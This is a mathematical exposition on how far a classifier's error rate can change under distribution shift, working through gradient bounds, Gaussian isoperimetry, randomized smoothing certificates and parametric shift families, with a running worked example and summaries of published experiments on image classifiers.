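### The direction of the shift

All these results use the norm of the gradient, which is the slope in the worst direction. If every input moves by the same vector $v$, the exact change in risk is

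$$\Delta = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_P\big[\nabla r(X+tv)\cdot v\big]\,dt,$$

and it involves only the component of the gradient along $v$.

The gradient's component along a given direction can be much smaller than the gradient's norm. The squared coordinates of a unit vector in 3,072 dimensions add up to 1, so they average 1/3,072. The component along a randomly chosen direction is therefore about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 1/55, of the norm.

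The running example with $s=1$ extends to many dimensions if the risk depends on the picture only through its component along a unit vector $u$, with $r(x)=\Phi(u\cdot x-2)$. For the camera that adds 0.1 to every coordinate, the distance is still 5.54 and the Lipschitz constant is still 0.399, so the Lipschitz bound is 2.2, which is vacuous for every $u$. If $u$ picks out a single coordinate, $u\cdot x$ moves by 0.1 and the risk rises by 0.011. A directional bound, which multiplies the steepest slope by this move, gives 0.040. If $u$ weights all coordinates equally, $u\cdot x$ moves by the full 5.54 and the risk rises by 0.915.

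The factor of 1/55 is a benchmark for a random direction, and it would be unsafe to assume it holds for real shifts. For example, a change in lighting brightens or darkens all the pixels together, and a classifier may well respond to that.

The worst case in a Wasserstein ball can also change the risk more than moving every input the same way, because it lets each input follow its own gradient. When all inputs make the same small move, the change in risk depends only on the average gradient, and gradients at different inputs can cancel. In the one-dimensional example, all the gradients point to the right, so none cancel.

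### Removing the directions that shift

If we know which directions the shift will take, we can train a classifier to ignore them. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a fixed pretrained network turns each image into a list of features $z$, and that the classifier uses a linear score $w\cdot z$. It divides the features into a stable part and a set of unstable directions. The probability of each label given the stable part must be the same in the source and the target, but the relation between the unstable directions and the label may change. For example, waterbirds may appear mostly over water in the source and mostly over land in the target.

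For the logistic loss, the target risk obeys

$$R_Q(w) \le R_P(w)+B(w)+\rho\,\lVert w_U\rVert.$$

Here $w_U$ is the component of $w$ along the unstable directions, $\rho$ limits the root mean square displacement of the features along any one of them, and $B(w)$ is the effect of a change in how often different stable features occur. The last term follows from the fact that the logistic loss changes by at most 1 per unit of score. A displacement $d$ therefore changes the loss by at most $|w\cdot d|$, and the average of $|w\cdot d|$ is at most $\rho\lVert w_U\rVert$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If $w$ has length 1 and $w_U$ has length 0.1, a displacement of 2 adds at most 0.2 to the risk, whereas a bound with the full gradient would allow 2.

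The method estimates the unstable directions from pairs of images that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the background behind the same bird. It subtracts the features of one image from those of the other, finds the few directions in which these differences are largest, and removes those directions from the features before fitting the classifier. With a finite number of noisy pairs, the estimated directions are slightly wrong, so some sensitivity remains. Once the pairs outnumber the features, the bound on the error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of pairs.

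On two data sets, coloured digits and birds on backgrounds, the projection raised the average accuracy on shifted data for each of eight training methods. In 15 of 16 comparisons, it also did better than a penalty on differing predictions within pairs. These results show that reducing the sensitivity helps, but they do not measure how close the bound is to the true risk. The projection can also lower accuracy on the source, where unstable features can be useful. It does not control $B(w)$, which must be bounded separately.

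### Estimating the distance from samples

The Lipschitz bound requires the Wasserstein distance, which is very hard to estimate accurately from samples of pictures. In the example with 3,072 coordinates, two independent pictures from the same source are about 78 apart, and the closest of 10,000 others is still about 75 away. Matching two samples therefore gives a distance of around 75 when nothing has shifted, whereas the shift we want to detect is 5.54. This overestimate shrinks only as $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ samples in $d$ dimensions, so in 20 dimensions, halving it takes about a million times as much data.

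Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, and in the 2026 version of the same work, split each sample in half and subtract the excess. Let $S_1,S_2$ be the halves from the source and $T_1,T_2$ those from the target. Their estimate of the squared distance is the absolute value of

$$\tfrac12\big[W(S_1,T_1)^2+W(S_2,T_2)^2-W(S_1,S_2)^2-W(T_1,T_2)^2\big].$$

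The distances within each distribution come only from sampling, so subtracting them leaves mostly the effect of the shift. In tests with 70-dimensional normal samples, the simple estimate was far too high, but the corrected one stayed close to the true distance.

The corrected estimate can also fall below the true distance, so a bound that uses it is an estimate, not a certificate. Chen and Xia prove that large errors become exponentially unlikely as the sample sizes grow, but only above some minimum sample size. The result they rely on has a minimum that grows exponentially with the dimension.

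Their risk bound also allows for changes in the labels:

$$R_Q \le R_P + K\,W + K_Y\,S.$$

$K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the input for a fixed label, and $K_Y$ is the corresponding constant for a change of label. The term $S$ is the average distance between the label distributions of matched source and target inputs. The term $W$ is a Wasserstein distance with an added entropy penalty, which spreads each source input over several nearby target inputs and makes the matching unique.

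They tested the bound on three real data sets:

| Data | Inputs to the bound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme stability, 9,000 mutations in 180 families | 20 raw features | Bound mostly just above the test error in 120 new families |
| ColoredMNIST, 70,000 digit images | 128 features from a small network | Bound tracked the test error during training |
| PACS, 9,991 images in several artistic styles | 2,048 features from a ResNet-50 | Bound looser, with the same trend as the error |

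For the two image sets, the bound is applied only to the network's last layer. This layer is linear, so its Lipschitz constant is easy to compute, while the constant for a whole ResNet-50 remains difficult to analyse. The distance $W$ then measures how far the features have moved. Two different images can have the same features but different labels, so a pure input shift can change the label probabilities given the features. The term $S$ must account for that change.

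In a synthetic test with 10 input dimensions, the bound was tighter than an earlier one by Zhao and colleagues (2019) when the shifts were large. But the input shift had little effect on the actual error, because the classifier had learned nearly the right rule. The bound cannot reflect this, because it multiplies the distance by the steepest slope wherever the inputs move.

$S$ also doesn't isolate a change in labelling, because the matched inputs differ and their label probabilities can too, even when the same labelling rule holds in both distributions. This difference corresponds to the term in the risk's gradient that comes from changing label probabilities. For the enzymes, $S$ made up a large part of the bound, and Chen and Xia conclude that a shift in the labels given the inputs drove the poor generalisation, but some of that $S$ may reflect how quickly stability varies between neighbouring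 enzymes.

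## What can be said about the error rate, which has no useful gradient?

The gradient bounds fail for the zero-one loss when every label is certain, because its gradient is zero away from the boundary of the error set and undefined on it.

One way around the lack of a useful gradient is to bound a surrogate, a smooth loss that is never smaller than the zero-one loss. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) lists several, including the logistic loss $\log_2(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is positive for a correct answer and grows with the classifier's confidence. The average surrogate loss is an upper bound on the error rate, but this bound can be far too high even before any shift. If a classifier labels every picture correctly with a margin of 1, its average logistic loss is 0.45, which gives a bound of 45% when the true error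 rate is zero.

### From the gradient to the boundary

In the running example, the mean squared gradient grows without limit as the width $s$ shrinks, but the average slope does not. It is 0.104 at $s=1$ and approaches $\varphi(2) = 0.054$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. This limit is the density of source pictures at the edge of the error set. In several dimensions, the corresponding quantity for an error set $E$ with edge $\partial E$ is the boundary measure

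$$P^+(E) = \int_{\partial E} p\,dS,$$

the source density added up over the surface that separates errors from correct answers.

The boundary measure $P^+(E)$ determines how many inputs lie near that surface. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* that, when the surface and density are smooth, the probability that an input lies within $t$ of the surface is $2t\,P^+(E)$ plus a remainder of order $t^2$. In the running example with $t=0.1$, $2t\,P^+(E)$ is 0.0108 and the exact probability is 0.0109.

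If no input moves further than $t$, new errors can come only from inputs that lay outside the error set but within $t$ of it. With $t=0.5$, these are the pictures with darkness between 1.5 and 2, which make up 0.0441 of the source, so the error rate can rise by at most 0.0441. The move to the right turns all of them into errors, so this bound is exact.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues split the worst-case error rate of an attacked classifier in the same way, into its ordinary error rate and the probability that a correctly classified input lies near the decision boundary. In their setting, an input keeps its label when it moves. In one example, they spread inputs evenly over an interval divided into strips of width $t$ with alternating labels. The best classifier makes no errors, but an attacker can move every input across a boundary, so the worst-case error rate is 100%. Under a pure input shift,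 the label would depend on the new position, and this classifier would still make no errors.

A classifier can have a low error rate and still have a large boundary measure. It could fail on many thin strips with a total probability of 0.0228, spaced so that every picture lies within 0.5 of a strip. If each picture can move by up to 0.5 in its own direction, the error rate can rise to 100%.

### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

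There is, however, a lower limit on the boundary measure. Isoperimetric problems ask which shape of a given size has the least boundary. In the plane the answer is a disc, and for a Gaussian distribution it is a half-space, the set of all points on one side of a flat plane. Let $P$ be the standard normal distribution in any number of dimensions, let $\varepsilon = P(E)$, and let $E_t$ contain every point within $t$ of $E$. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is

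$$P(E_t) \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)+t\big),$$

with equality when $E$ is a half-space. Subtracting $\varepsilon$, dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ go to zero gives $P^+(E) \ge \varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon))$. An error rate of 0.0228 therefore requires a boundary measure of at least 0.054, which the running example attains.

This gives a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do by moving each input separately. To get an upper bound on the damage from a shift, we need to restrict the shift, and the simplest restriction is that every input moves by the same vector.

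### The half-space bound

Let $P$ be a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and let $Q$ be the same Gaussian with its mean moved by a vector $\delta$. The density ratio is

$$w(x) = \exp\left(\frac{\delta\cdot x}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which rises in the direction of the move. Choose a threshold $k$ so that the half-space $H$ where $w \ge k$ has source probability $\varepsilon$. For any other error set $E$ with the same probability, write $1_H$ and $1_E$ for the functions that equal 1 on the set and 0 elsewhere. At every input,

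$$(1_H - 1_E)(w-k) \ge 0,$$

because the first factor can be positive only inside $H$, where $w \ge k$, and negative only outside it, where $w < k$. Averaging over the source gives $Q(H)-Q(E) \ge k\,(P(H)-P(E)) = 0$, so no error set does worse than the half-space. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the most powerful test between two distributions.

Along the direction of the move, the half-space begins at $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)$ from the source mean. After the move it begins $\lVert\delta\rVert$ closer to the mean, so the target error rate obeys

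$$\varepsilon_Q \le \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)+\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the running example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.0228) = -2$ and the limit is $\Phi(-1.5) = 0.0668$, which equals the true error rate. The chi-squared bound was 0.102. The classifier that failed when the average of 3,072 numbers exceeded 0.05 also attains the limit, because its error set is a half-space and the shift points directly into it.

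The proof still works if we replace $1_E$ by a pointwise risk between 0 and 1, so the bound also covers uncertain labels. For $s=1$, it limits the target risk to 0.180, an increase of 0.102. The true increase is 0.066. The Poincaré bound, which uses the gradient, limits the increase to 0.083, so it is tighter for this smooth risk.

Half-spaces are the worst error sets when all inputs move together and the best ones when each input moves separately. Suppose the classifier fails on pictures with darkness above 2.278 or below −2.278, which gives the same source error rate as the half-space, 0.0228. Increasing every picture's darkness by 0.5 raises the error rate to only 0.040, because the shift moves pictures away from one of the tails. If an attacker can move each picture by 0.5 in either direction, the error rate rises to 0.075. The half-space's error rate rises to 0.067 in both cases.

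The bound requires the source $P$ to be Gaussian and $Q$ to differ from it only in its mean. If the standard deviation of darkness rises from 1 to 1.5 and the mean stays at 0, the error rate rises from 0.0228 to 0.091, but the formula with $\delta=0$ gives no change. The variances can differ between directions as long as the shift doesn't change them, since we can measure $\delta$ in standard deviations along each principal direction.

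The highest possible target error rate also depends on the shape of the distribution. The Neyman–Pearson argument works for any known $P$ and $Q$, and in the worst case the errors fall on the inputs with the highest density ratio. For a source with variance 1, a shift of 0.5 and a source error rate of 0.0228, the highest possible target error rate is 0.046 for a two-sided exponential distribution, 0.067 for a Gaussian and 0.167 for a uniform distribution. The uniform distribution has the highest rate because 14% of the shifted inputs fall outside the source's range, where the source error rate places no limit on errors.

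### A test on image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input changed very slightly to make a classifier fail. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked whether such examples are surprisingly close to ordinary photographs, given how often classifiers fail on noisy ones. They took a photograph $x_0$ and added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each colour value, so the source is Gaussian. They assumed that the noise leaves the correct label unchanged.

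If the error set is a half-space and the classifier fails on a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, the distance from $x_0$ to the nearest error is

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

An error rate of 1% on noisy copies of a photograph at $\sigma = 0.1$ implies an error at a distance of 0.23 from the photograph. This distance does not depend on the number of dimensions, but the distance to a typical noisy copy does. That distance is about 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.54 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 photograph, where the nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

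Ford and colleagues tested five networks. Three classified CIFAR-10 images, one with ordinary training, one trained on noisy images and one trained on adversarial examples. The other two classified ImageNet photographs, one with ordinary training and one trained on noisy images. For each test image, the team found the noise level at which the network failed on 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient of the loss while staying within a set distance of the image. They plotted the results as medians over groups of 50 images, and most were close to the half-space formula. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors further away than the formula predicts.

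That comparison tests an approximation, because the nearest error could be farther from the original photograph if the error set is curved. A second comparison uses the isoperimetric inequality itself. Setting $P(E_t)$ to one half shows that, for any classifier, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. The team ran the search from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and took the median distance. All five networks came close to the limit. Adversarial training increased the distances on CIFAR-10 mainly by reducing the error rate in noise, which also raised the limit.

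The search may miss the nearest error, so each estimated distance is an upper limit on the true distance. The true distances could be well below the isoperimetric limit, which would make the error sets less like half-spaces than they appear. For one photograph of a panda, the half-space formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246. A search for one particular wrong label found an error at 0.189, but a search for any wrong label found one at 0.024. At the noise level used, a half-space that close would contain 38% of the noisy copies, so this part of the error set is presumably small or strongly curved.

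An adversarially trained network for MNIST digits was a clear exception. It resisted small changes better than an ordinary network but was less accurate in noise (78.2% against 96.9% at $\sigma=0.3$). It seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which protects it against small changes without making its error set resemble a half-space.

Each of these Gaussians is centred on a single image, so the results describe what happens around one photograph. They do not describe how the error rate changes between two camera sites, which would depend on how photographs as a whole are distributed. Good performance in noise also does not guarantee good performance under other changes. With the most severe loss of contrast in a benchmark of image corruptions, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86% for the ordinary network, 55% after adversarial training and 19% after training with noise of 0.1.

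### What other tests found

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) had earlier compared the error rate with the average distance to the nearest error for a whole data distribution, although an artificial one. The inputs lay on a high-dimensional sphere. Among error sets of a given size, the one furthest from the inputs on average is a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a plane. Three networks with very different architectures showed a similar relationship between error rate and average distance.

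Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, confirmed that random noise rarely reaches the errors closest to an image. They trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found a small adversarial change for 90% of the test images. For each of these images, they drew 2,000 random changes from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the adversarial change's length. When the radius was twice that length, at least one random change caused an error for 0.17% of the images. This share rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. For a pretrained ImageNet network, the share was 2.5% at ten times the length.

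The 41% also shows where the half-space approximation fails. If the boundary were flat and as far away as the adversarial example, only about one in 70 million random changes ten times that length would cross it, so 2,000 attempts would almost never succeed. Either the boundary curves towards the image in other directions, or the search missed closer errors. Ford and colleagues found that training on noise moderately improved resistance to adversarial changes, while Sutton and colleagues found little improvement and a large loss of accuracy.

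### Adding noise on purpose

Real data need not be Gaussian, but we can add Gaussian noise to every input before the classifier sees it. If $Z$ is standard normal noise, the error probability at $x$ becomes

$$\bar r(x) = \mathbb{E}[r(x+\sigma Z)],$$

which is the error rate under a Gaussian centred at $x$. Moving the input by a distance $d$ moves the centre by $d$, so the half-space bound gives

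$$\bar r(x') \le \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar r(x))+\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

for any classifier and any source distribution. The change is never more than the total variation distance between the two Gaussians, $2\Phi(d/2\sigma)-1$. The Lipschitz constant of $\bar r$ is therefore at most $0.399/\sigma$, even if the classifier's own error rate jumps from 0 to 1.

The running example already contains this construction, because the classifier with $s=1$ is the sharp classifier with noise of standard deviation 1 added to its input.

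*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) defines average-case robustness as the probability that a classifier returns a given label when its input is noisy. The usual test for adversarial examples checks only whether this probability is below 1.

If we classify many noisy copies and return the most common label, the answer is correct while the error probability is below one half. By the half-space bound, this holds for every move shorter than $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\bar r(x))$. For an error probability of 1% and $\sigma=0.1$, this radius is 0.23, the same as the distance to the nearest error in the half-space formula. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* that the radius depends on the variance of the noise and on the margin by which the label wins. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter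 gave the first tight analysis of the method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* and certified an accuracy of 59% on ImageNet against any change shorter than 57/255, or 0.22.

### A certificate for Wasserstein shifts

Certificates for single images assume a fixed limit on how far each image can move. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) instead limits the average distance that images move. Its classifier needs only one noisy copy of an image per prediction.

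Let $h(x,y)$ be any performance score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\bar h(x,y)$ be its average when the input is a random draw from a noise distribution around $x$. Suppose that the total variation distance between the noise distributions around two inputs is at most $\psi(d)$, where $d$ is the distance between the inputs and $\psi$ is increasing and concave. Then for every $Q$ with $W(P,Q)\le\varepsilon$,

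$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[\bar h]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\bar h]\big| \le \psi(\varepsilon).$$

As in the proof of the Lipschitz bound, we pair the source and target inputs to minimize their average distance. The scores of a pair at distance $d$ differ by at most $\psi(d)$, and because $\psi$ is concave, the average of $\psi(d)$ is at most $\psi$ of the average distance. For Gaussian noise, $\psi(\varepsilon) = 2\Phi(\varepsilon/2\sigma)-1$. The proof assumes that an input keeps its label when it moves, which Kumar and colleagues enforce by setting the distance between differently labelled inputs to infinity. It makes no assumption about the shape of $P$ or the smoothness of the network.

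The next table applies the theorem to the running example, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.5 and different amounts of added noise.

| Noise $s$ | Source error rate | Largest increase allowed | Certified limit | True error rate after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.023 | 1 | vacuous | 0.067 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.383 | 0.420 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.079 | 0.197 | 0.276 | 0.144 |
| 2 | 0.186 | 0.099 | 0.285 | 0.251 |
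| 4 | 0.314 | 0.050 | 0.364 | 0.358 |

Adding noise lowers the limit on how much the error rate can rise under a shift, but it raises the error rate on the source. The lowest certified limit on the error rate after the shift is 0.264, at a noise level of about 1.35. Without noise, the classifier's error rate after the move to the right is 0.067, so noise makes the result worse for this shift. However, the worst shift with the same average distance would move every picture with darkness between 0.143 and 2 just past the boundary. That would raise the error rate without noise to 0.443, which is above the 0.264 guaranteed with noise.

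### The cost in accuracy

Ford and colleagues measured the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks that they trained and tested at the same noise level. Their ordinary network reached 95% on clean images. Putting the accuracies in noise into the theorem of Kumar and colleagues, and ignoring sampling error, gives these guarantees:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy with no shift | Guaranteed for an average move of 0.1 | Guaranteed for an average move of 0.25 |
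|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 90.4% | 40.9% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 77.5% | 51.4% | 18.0% |
| 0.25 | 62.2% | 46.3% | 23.9% |

Guaranteeing even 51% accuracy for an average move of 0.1 would lower accuracy on the original images by 17.5 points. A modest change in lighting that adds 0.1 to every colour value moves an image by 5.54, and none of these noise levels gives any guarantee for a move that large. Kumar and colleagues also found that noise of 0.4 substantially reduced overall accuracy when they used their method against poisoned training data.

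Their certificates for visible changes use a different distance. They describe a colour shift by three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The shift multiplies each channel by 2 to the power of its number, then rescales the image to keep its maximum at 1. The distance between two images is the length of the vector of three numbers that turns one into the other, or infinity if no such vector exists. Doubling red and halving green is a shift of length $\sqrt2$. When the noise on the three numbers has a standard deviation of 10, one of the levels they used, this shift can lower the accuracy by at most 5.6 percentage points. With noise this large, one channel usually dominates the image.

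For some transformations, the noise can remove the effect of the shift entirely. Rotating all the hues in an image by a random angle, uniform over the full circle, gives the same distribution of images whatever the original rotation. Then $\psi=0$, and the accuracy is the same for every hue shift. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy was 87.9% for hue shifts of any size. For colour shifts it was 87.1%, using noise that keeps one random colour channel and sets the other two to zero. In both cases, this is also the accuracy on unshifted images, apart from a margin for sampling. It is 7 to 8 points below the 95% of Ford's ordinary network, but the architectures differ, so the gap is only a rough measure of the accuracy lost to the noise.

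*Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023), the later published version, added tests on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, which showed similar trends. Computing a certificate from 100,000 samples with 99.9% confidence took about 25 seconds. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of an ordinary network under random colour, hue or brightness shifts. A network trained on such shifts but used without noise was more accurate than the certified level, though it had no guarantee.

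These certificates cover only the transformation that the user chose. If a new camera site differs from the old one only in colour balance, the distance is finite and the certificate applies. If the vegetation also differs, no colour shift can turn the old pictures into the new ones, so the distance is infinite and the Gaussian colour noise gives no guarantee. Kumar and colleagues list weather patterns and facial expressions among the shifts that would need a different kind of distance, perhaps one learned from data.

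## How much will the risk vary across a whole family of shifts?

An ecologist who plans to put cameras at many new sites wants to know how much the error rate will vary among them. A limit on the worst shift of a given size does not tell her this. Suppose the sites differ in brightness. We can then describe each site by a number $\theta$, write $P_\theta$ for its input distribution with $P_0 = P$, and treat the risk as a function of that number:

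$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{P_\theta}[r(X)].$$

If $\theta$ follows a distribution across sites, the standard deviation of $R(\theta)$ measures how much the risk varies from site to site. The parameter can have several components, such as brightness and season.

In the running example, let site $\theta$ have normal inputs with mean $\theta$ and variance 1, and let $\theta$ be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau = 0.5$. The risk at a site is $\Phi\big((\theta-2)/\sqrt{1+s^2}\big)$. For $s=1$, the risk averages 0.091 across sites, with a standard deviation of 0.057.

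### Two formulas for the slope

The slope $R'(\theta)$ is the rate at which the risk changes as the shift grows. Let $p_\theta$ be the density of $P_\theta$. Differentiating $\int r\,p_\theta\,dx$ and using $\partial_\theta p_\theta = p_\theta\,\partial_\theta\log p_\theta$ gives the average of $r$ times the score, $S_\theta = \partial_\theta \log p_\theta$. The score averages zero because the total probability stays at 1, so

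$$R'(\theta) = \mathrm{Cov}_{P_\theta}(r, S_\theta).$$

This is the formula $\Delta = \mathrm{Cov}_P(r,w)$ for a very small shift, because the density ratio is then approximately $1+\theta S_0$. For the normal family, the score is $x-\theta$, and with $s=1$ the slope at $\theta=0$ is 0.104.

The second formula follows the inputs as they move. If a source input $X$ becomes $X_\theta$ at site $\theta$, the chain rule gives

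$$R'(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla r(X_\theta)\cdot \partial_\theta X_\theta\big],$$

the average input gradient along the displacement. Here every input moves at speed 1, so the slope at $\theta=0$ is the average slope of $r$, again 0.104. Integration by parts turns one formula into the other.

The covariance formula needs no gradient of $r$, so it applies to the hard error set. There the slope is the covariance of the errors with $x$, which is $\varphi(2) = 0.054$, the boundary measure from the previous section. One label per picture is enough, because random variation in the labels averages out of the covariance. With 10,000 labelled pictures, the standard error of this slope is about 0.0035. The displacement formula needs a smooth risk but no density, so it is useful for photographs, which are easy to brighten but have an unknown density.

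### A Poincaré inequality with few dimensions

We can now apply the Poincaré inequality to the distribution of $\theta$ instead of the distribution of inputs. With $C_\theta$ the Poincaré constant of that distribution,

$$\mathrm{Var}(R(\theta)) \le C_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\lVert\nabla R(\theta)\rVert^2\big].$$

For a normal $\theta$, the constant is $\tau^2 = 0.25$. With $s=1$, the mean squared slope is 0.0144, so the standard deviation of the risk is at most $0.5\sqrt{0.0144} = 0.060$. Its true value is 0.057.

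For comparison, we can apply the earlier Poincaré bound on the inputs to the risk change at each site, then take the root mean square over sites. The chi-squared divergence averages $\sqrt2-1 \approx 0.414$ over this family.

| Width $s$ | True standard deviation | Bound from the slope in $\theta$ | Bound from the input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.060 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.252 |
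| 0 (hard error set) | 0.042 | 0.048 | infinite |

The bound in $\theta$ barely changes as the classifier gets sharper, because we average over the inputs to get the slope $R'(\theta)$ before squaring it, and this average is smooth even when $r$ jumps. As with any move that all inputs share, opposite slopes also cancel in the average, and only the component of each slope along the move counts.

The advantage grows with the number of input dimensions. Suppose a camera adds $\theta$ to each of the picture's 3,072 independent normal coordinates, where $\theta$ has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the risk depends on one coordinate, with $s=1$, the standard deviation of the risk is 0.0104 and the bound in $\theta$ is 0.0105. The Lipschitz bound is 2.2, and the bound from the input gradient is infinite because the chi-squared divergence has no finite average. But the bound in $\theta$ can be large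 even when there are few parameters. If the risk depends equally on all the coordinates, the bound is 0.64, which is vacuous because the standard deviation of the risk cannot exceed 0.5.

A limit on the standard deviation also limits the risk for most sites. By Cantelli's inequality, at least 95% of sites have a risk no more than $\sqrt{19} \approx 4.36$ standard deviations above the average. For $s=1$, the standard deviation bound of 0.060 gives an upper limit of 0.35 on the risk at these sites, while the true 95th percentile is 0.20.

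To compute the bound, we need the slope throughout the family. Using only the slope at the old site gives $0.5\times0.104 = 0.052$, which is below the true 0.057, so it is only an approximation. We also need $\tau$, which we can estimate from past shifts. With 20 earlier sites, the estimate has a standard error of about 16%.

The constant depends on the kind of parameter. If $\theta$ is the time of year, it runs round a circle, and if all dates are equally likely, the constant is $(L/2\pi)^2$, where $L$ is the length of the year. An error rate that changes by a root mean square of 1 percentage point per month therefore has a standard deviation of at most $12/(2\pi) \approx 1.9$ points over the year. The risk has no derivative with respect to a parameter such as "which hospital", so the inequality doesn't apply. We would have to describe the hospitals by continuous quantities, such as average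 patient age, or measure the risk at several hospitals directly.

### Families built from known causes

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, use the covariance formula to search a family for its worst member. The user names the mechanisms that may change, such as how often doctors order a laboratory test for sick and for healthy patients, and gives each a parameter. The mechanisms must belong to an exponential family, which includes normal distributions and any distribution on a finite set of categories. The risk is then approximately

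$$R(\theta) \approx R(0) + \theta^\top g + \tfrac12\,\theta^\top H\theta,$$

where both $g$ and $H$ are covariances under the source. For a normal variable with variance 1, $g$ is the covariance of the loss with $x$, and $H$ is its covariance with the squared deviation of $x$ from its mean.

In the running example with $s=1$, both covariances are 0.104. For a move of 0.5, the approximation gives a risk of 0.1435, and the true risk is 0.1444. Thams and colleagues prove an error bound, which is 0.0021 here, but computing it also requires the covariances at the shifted sites. The two source covariances also give a rough standard deviation for the whole family, $\sqrt{\tau^2g^2+\tau^4H^2/2} = 0.055$.

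Their main test used a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated faces. The faces depended on attributes such as baldness and lipstick, whose frequencies the team could change through 31 parameters. For parameter vectors of length at most 2, the worst shift according to the approximation lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%, averaged over 100 simulations, compared with a predicted 86.3%. A search that instead estimated accuracy by reweighting the source data found milder shifts, with a true accuracy of 88.9% but a predicted accuracy of 82.1%, probably because it favoured shifts for which the weights happened to be noisy.

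The team also drew 400 random shifts of length 2, and all of them did less damage than the worst shift. This is expected because a random direction in 31 dimensions typically has only about 18% of its length along the gradient. If the linear term dominated, a worst-case loss of 3.8 points would imply a standard deviation of about 0.7 points across random directions.

The method needs only source data that record the attributes, not a sample of past shifts. The user must draw on knowledge of the field to choose the family of shifts and its size. This family does not include changes in how faces with the same attributes look. Thams and colleagues warn that a worst case over the wrong family can create false confidence.

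### Several images of the same object

Sometimes we cannot name the parameter but have pictures of the same object under different conditions. In *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017) group images by class and object identity, then add the variance of the prediction or of the loss within each group to the training objective. They assume an image has core features, which depend only on the class and the object, and style features such as brightness or posture, which can shift. Within a group only the style varies, so a classifier with a small penalty relies little on style.

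The variance within groups also bounds the spread of the risk. Let the loss depend on an object $o$ and a style $\theta$ that is independent of the object. The risk at $\theta$ is an average over objects, and the variance of an average is at most the average of the variances:

$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}_o[\ell(o,\theta)]\big) \le \mathbb{E}_o\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta(\ell(o,\theta))\big].$$

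If we treat each source picture in the running example as an object whose darkness changes by $\theta$, the right-hand side implies that the standard deviation of the risk is at most 0.079 when $s=1$. This bound is looser than 0.060 because rises in risk for one object cannot cancel falls for another.

One of their examples shows how much reliance on style can raise a classifier's error. They trained a network to tell whether a person in a photograph wears glasses, using images in which people with glasses appeared at lower image quality. The network misclassified under 2% of new images with the same link between quality and glasses, but 65% when the team reversed that link.

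The method needs no record of which site each image came from, and only a small fraction of the images need an identity label. But images within the groups must differ in the features that will later shift. If the photographs in each pair differ in posture but not in image quality, the penalty does not reduce the classifier's reliance on image quality.

### Shifts as extra sampling noise

In other cases a shift has no single cause. Many small accidents in how people collect data may each make some inputs slightly more or less common. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2022), in *Calibrated inference*, model this by dividing the source into $m$ parts of equal probability, multiplying the probability of each part by an independent random weight $W$, and rescaling the total to 1. Let $v$ be the variance of $W$ divided by its squared mean. For large $m$, the average of any function $\psi$ over $n$ examples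 from the shifted distribution then has variance

$$\left(\frac1n+\frac vm\right)\mathrm{Var}_P(\psi)$$

around its source value. The random shift acts like additional sampling noise, and collecting more examples does not reduce it.

The chi-squared divergence of such a shift is about $v$. The worst shift of that size changes the risk by $\sqrt{v\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}$. The typical change under a random shift is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt m$, because a random shift rarely concentrates on the errors. For the hard error set with $v = 0.284$ and $m = 1{,}000$, the worst-case change is 0.079 and the standard deviation of the change under a random shift is 0.0025.

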